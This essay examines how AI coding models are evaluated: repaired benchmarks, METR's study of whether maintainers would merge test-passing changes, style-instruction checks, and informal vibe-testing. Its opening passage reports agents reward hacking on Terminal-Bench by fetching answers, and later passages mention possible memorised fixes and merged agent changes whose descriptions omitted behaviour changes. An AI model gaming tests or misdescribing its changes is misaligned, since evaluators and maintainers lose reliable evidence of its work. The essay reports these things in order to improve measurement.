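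Since August, Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index has given a score of zero to any Terminal-Bench attempt that passes by reward hacking. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that an AI judge reads the record of every passing attempt and decides whether the agent obtained the answer or worked it out. Reading documentation is allowed, and so is searching for the solution without finding it. This keeps the test closer to real work than a total ban on the internet would, but it makes the result depend on the judge. On one family of tasks in *BAITBENCH*, one judge found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and another in 21.0%.

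The most thorough repair so far is SWE-Bench Pro V2, by Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and the AI company Reflection. It corrects or removes faulty tasks and cuts the agent off from everything except the model. It then applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and grades it there, so changes the agent made elsewhere don't count. Grading this way caught several attempts that the old grader would have passed. To check each corrected task description, an engineer who had not seen the original solved the task from the new text alone.

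Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the repaired benchmark's 642 tasks (99.4%), Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. The repair made the scores more trustworthy but also showed that the benchmark was nearly saturated. The benchmark still separates weaker systems, which score as low as 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but Dan and colleagues say even this subset can't rank the top four.

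Testing every model in the same scaffold is only a partial remedy. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds, and two of the models' scores varied by less than 2 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 84.1% in one scaffold and 91.6% in another, so using a single scaffold for all the models could have lowered its score by 7.5 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing each model in several scaffolds. Artificial Analysis instead ranks combinations of model, scaffold and settings, which is closer to what a customer buys but doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

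Neither kind of repair addresses what happened in training. Dan and colleagues point out that the public fixes are older than the models they tested, so a model may have memorised a fix that it can no longer look up. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a partial defence for tasks whose official tests are public. Programs are also graded on altered versions of those tests, so one that merely contains the memorised answers fails. A model trained on thousands of similar tasks would still pass, and its score would not measure how well it does on other kinds of task.

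## What can code that passes the tests still lack?

A benchmark score reflects only the benchmark's kind of task and the behaviour its tests check. So even a model that scores well on new problems with sound tests may write code that a software team would reject.

### The work that HumanEval leaves out

HumanEval's problems are stand-alone functions, so a model never has to find the right file in a large project, reuse an existing function, or change one part of a program without breaking another.

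Coverage is narrow even for stand-alone functions. Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, had five postgraduate students label all 164 HumanEval problems and 164 random problems from MBPP. For each problem, the students chose the one programming concept that mattered most for solving it, from a list of 38, and rated the difficulty:

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Five most common concepts together | 72.1% | 77.3% |
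| Advanced concepts | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Rated easy | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Rated medium | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Rated hard | 0.6% | 0% |

The five common concepts are mathematics, control flow and conditions, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts never came up, including trees, graphs and object-oriented programming, a way of organising code that many large Python projects use. Some of the fourteen may play a minor part in a problem, because the students could give each problem only one label. The difficulty ratings depend on the raters, who all had experience of competitive programming.

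Yadav and colleagues then wrote a benchmark of 185 problems, five for each concept. GPT-4 solved 12.4% of them with one attempt and GPT-3.5 solved 7.2%, far below their HumanEval scores. But the new problems also differ from HumanEval's in difficulty and presentation. Four-fifths are medium or hard, and Yadav and colleagues rewrote each one as a story. For example, a classic exercise about the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter became a question about car brands at a show. Either difference could lower scores, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar concepts.

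The 38 concepts come from websites for practising programming, and they leave out much of an engineer's job, such as finding out what colleagues want. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, places models in a simulated software company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Part of the gap arises because a single missed requirement can leave an assignment unfinished even if most of its tests pass.

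### A working change that fails review

In most software projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. The FrontierCode benchmark takes its tasks from such maintainers and includes their conditions for merging in its scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a C++ project called jsonschema, in which the model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and send every warning in the program through it.

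Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wanted every line to go through the new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the others straight to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages in C++. The user sees the same text because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to that channel too. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen.

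A test of the program's current output can't catch this. The maintainer had made it a condition of merging, so the change failed. Another maintainer might have merged the change and tidied it up later.

### Would maintainers merge what the tests accept?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers reject changes that pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), it recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest.

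The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR put each change into a private copy of the project on GitHub, and a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes. The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, the human-written fixes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from people, though they may have recognised some of the gold patches.

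The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches. On average, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches that maintainers disagree about. METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate to expect from these reviewers and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accepted a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The same adjustment leaves the automated scores unchanged, because all the gold patches pass the tests.

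On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. By this calculation, maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for their strictness. METR describes the share as roughly half.

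Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the reviewers wrongly reject good changes at the same rate whoever wrote them, and that they never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad changes, the adjusted rate overstates the models' performance. The 68% figure is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real for these reviewers and models, but its size is approximate.

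METR counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 such changes for 27 tasks and found a valid change that had failed the tests for only one task. OpenAI's audit found over-strict tests in 49 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Both findings could be right, because METR's check was small and didn't use a random sample, and a change that fails an over-strict test may also have real faults.

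### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the change didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor. Poor code might be long-winded or ignore the project's conventions.

The first two reasons concern whether the program works, so part of METR's gap comes from tests that miss faulty behaviour. EvalPlus found the same weakness in HumanEval, and better tests could reduce it. Even perfect tests of behaviour would not catch problems of style and structure.

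The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted hardly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, although on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

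METR doesn't take the rejections as proof that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas most human programmers revise their work after review. The human-written patches were finished versions, so the study doesn't compare people and models under equal conditions. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

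The review was somewhat artificial. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, which makes reviewing harder. At METR's request, they also ignored missing tests. This favours the models, because a real project might refuse a change without tests.

### Are merge rates improving?

METR found only weak evidence that the acceptance rate is rising more slowly than the automated score. Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score.

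*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, uses the same data to draw a bolder conclusion, that models had not become better at programming for over a year. The post compares three descriptions of the merge rates: a steady rise, a single step up, and no change. It tests each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its merge rate from the others. No change gives the best predictions.

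Five models are far too few to support this. Based on the errors in the post, the flat line typically misses by about 10 percentage points and the steady rise by about 11, so the two predict almost equally well. Each adjusted acceptance rate also has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of tasks alone. A real improvement of several points a year could easily go unnoticed.

METR also expressed the gap in time by estimating how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes by the automated score and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers the large gap robust but warns against inferring a trend from such estimates, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

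These models are now old, and METR's *Notes*, which run to mid-November 2026, include no repeat of the study with newer ones. Results from FrontierCode suggest that models have since become better at meeting maintainers' conditions. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led the benchmark's main set of 100 tasks with 34.3%, and by September two newer models had scored about 53% on version 1.1. The comparison isn't exact because the scoring changed between versions. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the revised benchmark gives zero to runs that use the internet unfairly.

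### What happens in real projects

Maintainers accept AI-written changes more often in some real projects than they did in METR's study. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests it examined. These were all refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The higher rate is compatible with METR's result because, in ordinary use, people can discard an agent's bad attempts before anyone else sees them and revise a change after a reviewer comments.

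A merge is also imperfect evidence that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. In 14, generated tests revealed a change in behaviour that the description didn't mention. Most of the fixes came with tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown the maintainers that the fix worked.

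Reviewers find different faults by reading code than by measuring it. A maintainer who reads the `LOG_WARNING()` change can see that it will cause trouble later, but would struggle to tell by reading whether a change makes a program 10% faster.

### Can a program check style?

Human review is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to automate the parts that follow clear rules. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as *Vibe Checker*, presents 30 coding instructions, and a program can check whether code follows each one. Nine concern style, nine logic and structure, six documentation, four error handling, and two the use of libraries. For example, one limits lines to 79 characters, and another limits the number of branches in a function.

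Most of the checks use Ruff, a linter (a tool that looks for breaches of coding rules without running the program). Zhong and colleagues removed instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed, without a loss of correctness, more than 90% of the time, so the remaining instructions are harder to follow than a typical style guide.

The researchers added five instructions to each of 1,140 practical tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model chose instructions that suited the problem and didn't contradict one another. In one setting, the tested model received all five instructions with the problem. In the other, it wrote a first version and then received the instructions one at a time.

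When given everything at once, the best of the 31 models, Claude Opus 4, followed all five instructions on only 46.8% of the practical tasks. It followed about 86% of the individual instructions. If its failures were independent, it would follow all five about 47% of the time (0.86^5). So a model can follow each rule of a project's style guide fairly reliably and still break at least one in most of its programs.

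The instructions also made programs less likely to pass their tests, although none required the code to behave differently. On the practical tasks, five instructions lowered pass@1 by an average of 5.8% of its original value when given together and 9.3% when given one at a time. Revising the code step by step helped models follow the instructions but gave them more chances to break the code. Claude Opus 4, however, did slightly better with all the instructions in one request than with none.

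### Do users prefer models that follow instructions?

Rankings on Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code suggestions, agree poorly with benchmark scores. Partly for this reason, Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether how well models follow instructions helps explain which ones people prefer. They compared their results with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The coding ratings come from more than 800,000 votes.

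For seven of the leading models, the figures on practical tasks were as follows:

| Model | pass@1 | Followed a single instruction | LMArena coding rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 88.8% | 1481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.4% | 82.2% | 1470 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 82.9% | 1467 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.8% | 84.9% | 1460 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.2% | 85.0% | 1454 |
| o4-mini | 52.3% | 84.8% | 1428 |
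| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.4% | 81.7% | 1419 |

Among these seven models, pass@1 is almost unrelated to the order of the ratings. o4-mini has the highest pass@1 but the second-lowest rating, while GPT-5 has the lowest pass@1 but the third-highest rating. The rank correlation with the ratings (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is about −0.04 for pass@1 and 0.39 for instruction-following. With only seven models, even 0.39 could easily be due to chance.

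Zhong and colleagues used a larger group of models and calculated a combined score, αI + (1 − α)F, where I is the share of tasks on which the model followed a single instruction, F is pass@1, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. On the practical tasks, the combined score matched the ratings best when the weight on instruction-following was 0.4 by linear correlation, or 0.7 by rank correlation. Instruction-following alone correlated with the ratings more strongly than correctness alone, by more than 0.1 in rank correlation. On contest problems, correctness predicted the ratings better.

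Zhong and colleagues conclude that people value both correctness and instruction-following. This is plausible, but the method favours mixtures. They chose the weight α that best fitted the ratings, and the options included α = 0, which counts correctness alone. The best-fitting weight therefore can't do worse than correctness alone on the same data, even if instruction-following has no effect on users' choices. A fairer test would fix the weight first and then use it to predict the ratings of other models.

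The votes also don't show that users care about line lengths or branches in particular. Users may be voting for a model that follows such rules because it also explains its code well or understands vague requests. The rules leave out much of what METR's maintainers could object to, such as poor design, because no linter can check it.

### Useful code that fails its tests

A program can also fail its tests and still save a programmer work. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) gave 49 professional programmers five early code models' solutions to HumanEval problems. One solution, meant to count even and odd digits, failed only because it lacked a call to Python's absolute-value function, which a programmer could add in seconds.

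The participants saw each generated program beside the reference solution. They judged whether the two did the same thing, how useful the generated one would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct. After excluding three participants for careless answers, the researchers had ratings for 290 programs:

| Test result | Programs | At least "somewhat useful" |
|---|---|---|
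| Passed | 77 | 75 (97%) |
| Failed | 213 | 90 (42%) |

The amount of work remaining mattered most to these programmers. Their ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with expected effort, compared with 0.87 for perceived accuracy.

The 42% is probably too high for HumanEval as a whole. Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which the tests disagreed with edit similarity, a measure of how few characters must change to turn the program into the reference solution. The two disagreed on about 30% of the problems for the strongest model but on two-thirds of the sample. The sample therefore contained unusually many failed programs that were nearly right.

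The participants could also see the correct answer, which makes an error easier to find. A programmer at work would first have to notice that the program was wrong. That may take only a moment for a one-line suggestion, but it could take longer than writing the code when an agent has changed a dozen files.

Dibia and colleagues proposed a score that gives 1 to a program that passes the tests and gives a failing program its edit similarity to the reference, so a failing program that is 93% similar gets 0.93. This score correlated with the usefulness ratings at 0.70, compared with about 0.61 for the test result alone. It would suit an assistant that suggests code for a person to edit. But if a program goes into use without anyone reading it, 0.93 is far too high a score for code that crashes on negative numbers.

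### A correlation of 0.92

*Beyond Pass@k: Developing Human-Centric Evaluation Metrics for AI Pair Programmers* (2026), which shares only its main title with the paper by Dragoi and colleagues, reports much closer agreement between pass@1 and human-centred quality. It introduces the Human-Centric Composite Score (HCCS), which combines readability, adherence to a developer's style and ease of review. Its benchmark has 1,800 coding tasks with review notes from 120 developers. Across six model families, the correlation between pass@1 and HCCS was 0.92.

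If this holds generally, a buyer who wants readable code could usually rely on test scores to choose a model. But six data points leave a lot of room for error, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Much weaker models tend to be worse at everything, so including them raises the correlation. Among leading models with similar test scores, it could be much lower. Even in this comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest HCCS of the models without extra training but not the highest pass@1.

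A high correlation can also exist alongside a large gap like the one METR found. Suppose three models pass the tests on 40%, 60% and 80% of tasks, and maintainers accept their changes on 16%, 36% and 56%. The correlation is 1 because the acceptance rate is always 24 percentage points below the pass rate. The test scores rank the models correctly but greatly overstate how much of their work a project could use.

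A correlation between models' averages also doesn't show that the individual programs that pass are the readable ones. For example, six hypothetical models might pass the tests 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time and write readable code at the same rates, while within each model, whether a program passes is unrelated to whether it is readable. The correlation across the six models would again be 1, but in a pool with equal numbers of programs from each, the correlation between passing and being readable would be only about 0.12. One in five of the best model's passing programs would still be hard to read.

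The 0.92 can therefore help someone choose a model, but it gives a maintainer little reason to merge a particular change without reading it. Dibia and colleagues' figure of about 0.61 is closer to what the maintainer needs because it compares test results with usefulness for individual programs. But it pools programs from five models of very different strength, so it partly reflects differences between the models.

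Training can also weaken the link between correctness and quality. Fine-tuning models on pairs of better and worse code raised HCCS by 16 points and lowered pass@1 by 1 point. In a separate trial, people took 28% less time to review code optimised for HCCS and found more of its defects. A buyer who looked only at pass@1 would have thought the fine-tuned models slightly worse.

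## How do practitioners judge code models informally?

Many developers choose a model by trying it on their own work, which they call vibe-testing. They give models their own prompts and judge the answers by their own criteria, without fixing the tasks or the scoring rule in advance. A vibe-test can last an evening or several months. Companies that build programming tools also rely on vibe-testing, alongside their own automated tests.

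### Companies that found HumanEval uninformative

Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, posted HumanEval scores in a thread describing ChatGPT as the best code model of the time. A reader replied that the problems might have leaked into ChatGPT's training data. Sanger agreed that this was possible, but said that when he used ChatGPT in Cursor it "qualitatively feels much better" than two earlier OpenAI models. Leaked HumanEval solutions would hardly have helped with his everyday requests, so using the model was a reasonable check, though it gave only one person's impression.

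In August 2023, Phind advertised its models by their HumanEval scores. When it announced its seventh model, it still reported a score of 74.7% but called HumanEval "a poor indicator of real-world helpfulness". By then it had run earlier versions on its service and collected detailed feedback from users.

Writing for Codeium, another maker of a programming assistant, Matt objects in *Why You Should Not Trust All the Numbers You See* that a HumanEval problem is a single function in an otherwise empty file. Codeium's users write in the middle of lines, switch between functions and depend on code elsewhere in a large project. They also care about speed and ease of use, which HumanEval doesn't measure.

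Codeium used its developers' impressions alongside more formal tests. It first deleted pieces of functions from public projects, had its model fill the gaps, and ran the projects' own unit tests. Its developers then used the new model in their daily work. Finally, it gave the old and new versions to different groups of users and compared the results. Matt warns that gut feelings are "hit and miss", partly because programmers are proud of their craft and slow to admit that they need a tool.

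Cursor's founders gave more weight to impressions in an October 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Cursor Team*). Michael Truell said that public benchmarks were contaminated and too tidy, so many companies have people play with a model and report what they think. He said this was a large part of some employees' jobs at one or two of the companies that train models. Cursor also relied heavily on these judgements, in addition to its private tests. Sanger, another founder, said that OpenAI's o1 did well on hard interview-style problems but didn't seem to grasp his rough intent as well as Claude Sonnet did.

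### A weekend with a new model

In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) describes an accidental comparison of two models. Anthropic gave him early access to Claude Opus 4.5, and over two days he used it to work on a new version of his database tool sqlite-utils. The model did most of the work on 20 sets of changes, which touched 39 files and added about 2,000 lines. His access ran out before he had finished, so he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

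Willison concluded that his tasks had failed to separate the models, not that the models were equally good, and that real programming was a less effective test than he had expected. As with a saturated benchmark, a task that both models can do can't show which is stronger.

Willison later changed his view. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, he calls November 2025 an inflection point, after which code from the newest models needed much less close attention. Opus 4.5 came out that month. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also noticed the change late. In *Claude Code Hits Different*, he reports a meaningful jump "over the last few weeks" and finds it odd that the model responsible came out on 24 November. For months before that, he had gone back and forth on whether OpenAI's Codex or Claude felt best.

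The delay could mean that a weekend is too short to notice a drop in mistakes, since it takes hundreds of requests to estimate how often a mistake occurs if it appears once in fifty. Or it could mean that enthusiasm spread among developers who read each other's posts. These accounts aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The engineer Sean Goedecke describes a similar experience with GPT-5 in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*. The mood at its launch was very negative, but three months later a version of it had become his preferred model for programming with agents. He tests a model by giving it a task that he is also working on himself, so he loses little if it fails and gets a second opinion if it succeeds. Doing the work too makes the method slow, but someone who hasn't thought about a problem can't easily tell whether the model's solution is good.

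Goedecke adds that a tester may be unable to see progress beyond their own level. He would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s and to a modern one, so he might think from his games alone that chess programs had stopped improving. The comparison only partly fits programming, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works, even if they couldn't have written it.

Time also limits how many models a person can judge. Olshansky, in *vibe checks are all you need*, tried an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters and decided, with no formal process, that he still preferred GPT-4. He compares getting used to a model to building rapport with a colleague, and quotes Willison as needing a few weeks with each model to learn its strengths and weaknesses. Some of that rapport is useful, because a user learns how to phrase requests for a particular model, but it also gives the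 familiar model an advantage over one the user has tried for only an afternoon.

### Favourite prompts and private task lists

Testers can save time by giving every new model the same few prompts. In his best-known prompt, Willison asks for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawings make differences between models easy to see, but Goedecke points out that they become hard to rank once they are all fairly good. For example, it is unclear whether a drawing with the pelican's feet on the pedals is better than one with spokes on the wheels. He sees a similar problem with trick questions. Models used to fail when asked where a ball is after someone puts it in a box and the box in a pocket. A question they still fail has to be so tricky that failing it reveals little about a model's general ability.

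A list of real tasks that earlier models failed is more informative. Willison advises people to keep one, though he says he let his own lapse as new models solved his tasks. *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (ezyang, 2025) recommends building a personal benchmark from problems one has already given to a model, which takes little extra effort. Such a list falls between vibe-testing and a benchmark. The results are comparable because every model gets the same tasks, but the tasks come from one person's work. The list becomes saturated like any benchmark, and a list made only of one model's failures biases comparisons against that model.

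Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, keeps a more elaborate private test. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, he describes connecting a Claude Opus model to a space-flight simulator and telling it to build a rocket and land on the moon. The model ran for 12 to 16 hours without success. Its rocket would run out of fuel in orbit, so it would add a lot more, and the rocket would then be too heavy to leave the atmosphere. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5 landed on the moon in a couple of hours. Its first flight also came back down, but Schmidt found from the record that the model had planned that flight as a trip to orbit to collect measurements.

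A pass-or-fail test would have recorded only one failure and one success. Schmidt read the record and learned how the second model had worked, and he now expects it to do well on problems he doesn't know how to solve. He was generalising from very few runs of an unusual task, so this is a hypothesis to test on other work.

### Staff use before release and customers' praise after it

Companies make product decisions on similar evidence. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, Boris Cherny of Anthropic recalls that early versions of Claude Code found relevant files by looking them up in an index of the project. His team then let the model search the files itself, over as many rounds as it needed, and this did far better. When the interviewer asked on which benchmark, Cherny answered that there were some internal ones but that it was "mostly vibes". He also favored the change because an index goes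 out of date and has to be stored somewhere secure. In the same interview, his colleague Cat Wu said that most of Anthropic's research team used Claude Code every day, so the people who train the models see their failures firsthand.

Staff can also misjudge what customers will tolerate. In November 2025 Amp, which makes a coding agent, replaced Claude with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its main model. Amp's *Gemini 3 Pro* mentions that the model had drawn more ecstatic messages in the company's internal chat than any other. About a week later, Amp switched to Claude Opus 4.5. Amp's *Opus 4.5* explains that what the staff had experienced as rough edges had become very frustrating, and costly, for users. It includes figures from the company's own measurements:

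| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | 37.1% | 53.7% | 57.3% |
| Average cost of a conversation | $2.75 | $2.04 | $2.05 |
| "Off-the-rails" cost | 8.4% | 17.8% | 2.4% |
| Median time | 2.4 min | 4.3 min | 3.5 min |

Amp doesn't define the off-the-rails cost, but it is presumably the share of spending on runs that went astray. Gemini beat Sonnet by almost 17 points on the internal tests, which was consistent with the staff's enthusiasm. The staff had also noticed the faults, but gave them less weight than the users did. Amp was more careful before the second switch. It warned in *Try Claude Opus 4.5 With Us* that a model may perform differently in production than in early access, and it let customers try Opus for two days before making it the default.

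Companies that train models also publish their customers' impressions. The account of Schmidt's moon landing comes from a customer story on Anthropic's website. It reports that he no longer had to repeat his goals to the model, and it describes Cursor as an unusually neutral judge because it offers models from every major company. Schmidt's observations are specific and may well be accurate. But Anthropic chose which customer to feature and which remarks to print, and it would not have featured a disappointed customer. Insiders' accounts have the same drawback. In *What's New in Gemini 3.0*, Osmani writes "from the inside" that Gemini 3 was much better at breaking a vague request into concrete steps.

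### A survey of vibe-testers

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited through sites such as X and Reddit, about how they judge models informally. Almost half called themselves experts in AI, almost half had another technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. The survey found that 82% had vibe-tested a model. The researchers told participants that this meant using their own prompts or tasks to judge how a model performs, whether on purpose or unconsciously. The share is high partly because this definition covers almost anyone who has tried a new model and formed an opinion.

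The participants could choose several answers when asked about their methods and criteria. Their most common methods were trying tasks from their own work (73%) and comparing different models' outputs (65%), and 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see what a model would do. Few were systematic, and about half improvised their prompts each time. Only 10% had a consistent set of prompts, and 18% always used one favourite prompt. When judging the answers, 92% looked for correctness, which the benchmarks also measure, but many also looked for clarity (59%) and fit with their own way of working (41%).

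The researchers also asked whether a model had ever felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested, and 86% of those who answered said yes. One such model in several years would be enough for a yes, so this figure doesn't show that participants reject benchmarks. When asked how closely their impressions matched published results, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely), half chose 5 or 6, and nobody chose 1 or 7. Participants seem to have found benchmark scores roughly right, with exceptions.

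The sample can't show how common vibe-testing is among programmers. It includes only 51 people, and those who volunteer for a survey about trying out AI models are probably more interested in trying them than most.

### Personal prompts and personal criteria

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each comparison had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and give a qualitative judgement. The researchers used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests and suggest labels, then checked and revised the results.

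The researchers derived a two-part definition from the survey and the comparisons. Vibe-testers personalise both what they test and how they judge the answers. The researchers list seven ways the tests vary, including the type of task, how much the prompt leaves unspecified, and whether it comes with material such as existing code. They also list eleven aspects of judging, including correctness, clarity, mental effort, fit with the user's work, and how hard the model is to steer.

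In one comparison on the website Tom's Guide, the reviewer asked for an explanation in terms of cooking, for readers without technical knowledge, and praised one answer for being clear, intuitive and familiar. A different reviewer could have used the same prompt and preferred a shorter answer.

The researchers searched for comparisons with words such as "feels" and "vibes", and kept a varied selection. The collection is therefore a good source of examples, but it doesn't show how often people judge models in each way.

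### An automatic vibe-test

Itzhak and colleagues then built a program that imitates the practice, to see whether personal prompts and criteria change which model wins. It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile of what that user asks for and values.
2. A language model rewrites benchmark problems as that user might put them, without changing the task.
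3. Two models answer each problem, and an LLM judge (a language model that stands in for a person) compares the answers from the user's point of view.

For the main experiments, the researchers wrote four profiles: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. They used 100 problems each from MBPP+ and HumanEval+. One MBPP+ problem is a single-sentence request for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the beginner's version, the user asks for plain code to copy into a notebook, a short explanation before each piece, and a few small experiments to try afterwards. In the advanced developer's version, the user asks for only the finished function and a very brief note on the idea and its efficiency.

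If only one of the two programs passes the tests, it wins. Otherwise the judge picks the better answer on each of seven qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's work, and the evaluation combines these choices using weights from the profile. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems neutrally, without any information about the user.

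One of the largest changes came when GPT-5.1 competed with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from OpenAI. GPT-5.1 won the following shares of comparisons:

| Profile | MBPP+, original | MBPP+, reworded | MBPP+, personalised | HumanEval+, original | HumanEval+, reworded | HumanEval+, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% | 3% | 12% | 60% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
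| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% | 12% | 20% | 39% |
| Advanced | 91% | 93% | 58% | 85% | 87% | 63% |

Correctness explains little of this, because both models passed the tests about 94% of the time on the original MBPP+ problems. Itzhak and colleagues read some of the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long answers like a tutor's. With the original prompts, the judges marked GPT-5.1 down for not explaining its code to a beginner, although the prompts didn't say that a beginner was asking. Once the prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 supplied them and usually won.

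The advanced developer's results moved the other way, probably because GPT-OSS-20B also writes less when asked to. A model's default style therefore matters less when users state what they want. A beginner who types one-line requests would be right to choose GPT-OSS-20B, while one who asks for explanations might do better with GPT-5.1.

The effect varied across other pairs of models. For the beginner on MBPP+, GPT-5.1's share against the older GPT-4o rose from 9% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's share against the small open model Gemma 3 4B rose from 48% to 93%. Qwen3-32B's share against the smaller Qwen3-14B stayed at 54%.

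Longer prompts alone don't explain the result. When the researchers added only one to three words in another control, so that the beginner asked for "a simple function", GPT-5.1's share against GPT-OSS-20B still rose from 3% to 16%. On 25 problems, they also tested two profiles based on real people's public posts and videos. For a beginner from Reddit, the share rose from 4% to 68%, much as it had for the invented beginner.

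### How far to trust the 77%

Personalisation helped GPT-5.1 with the beginner in every version of the experiment, but the size of the effect depended on the judges and on which model rewrote the prompts. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised prompts, competed, and served as one of three judges. GPT-OSS-20B also competed and judged. When only the verdicts of the third judge, Qwen3-14B, were counted, GPT-5.1's share for the beginner still rose from 7% to 72%. But when Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did no judging, the share rose only from 4% to 40%, so GPT-OSS-20B still won most comparisons.

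To check the LLM judges, six graduate students took the point of view of either the beginner or the advanced developer and compared answers. On original prompts, they agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time and with one another 94%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the researchers had left out very long answers and pairs on which the LLM judges disagreed.

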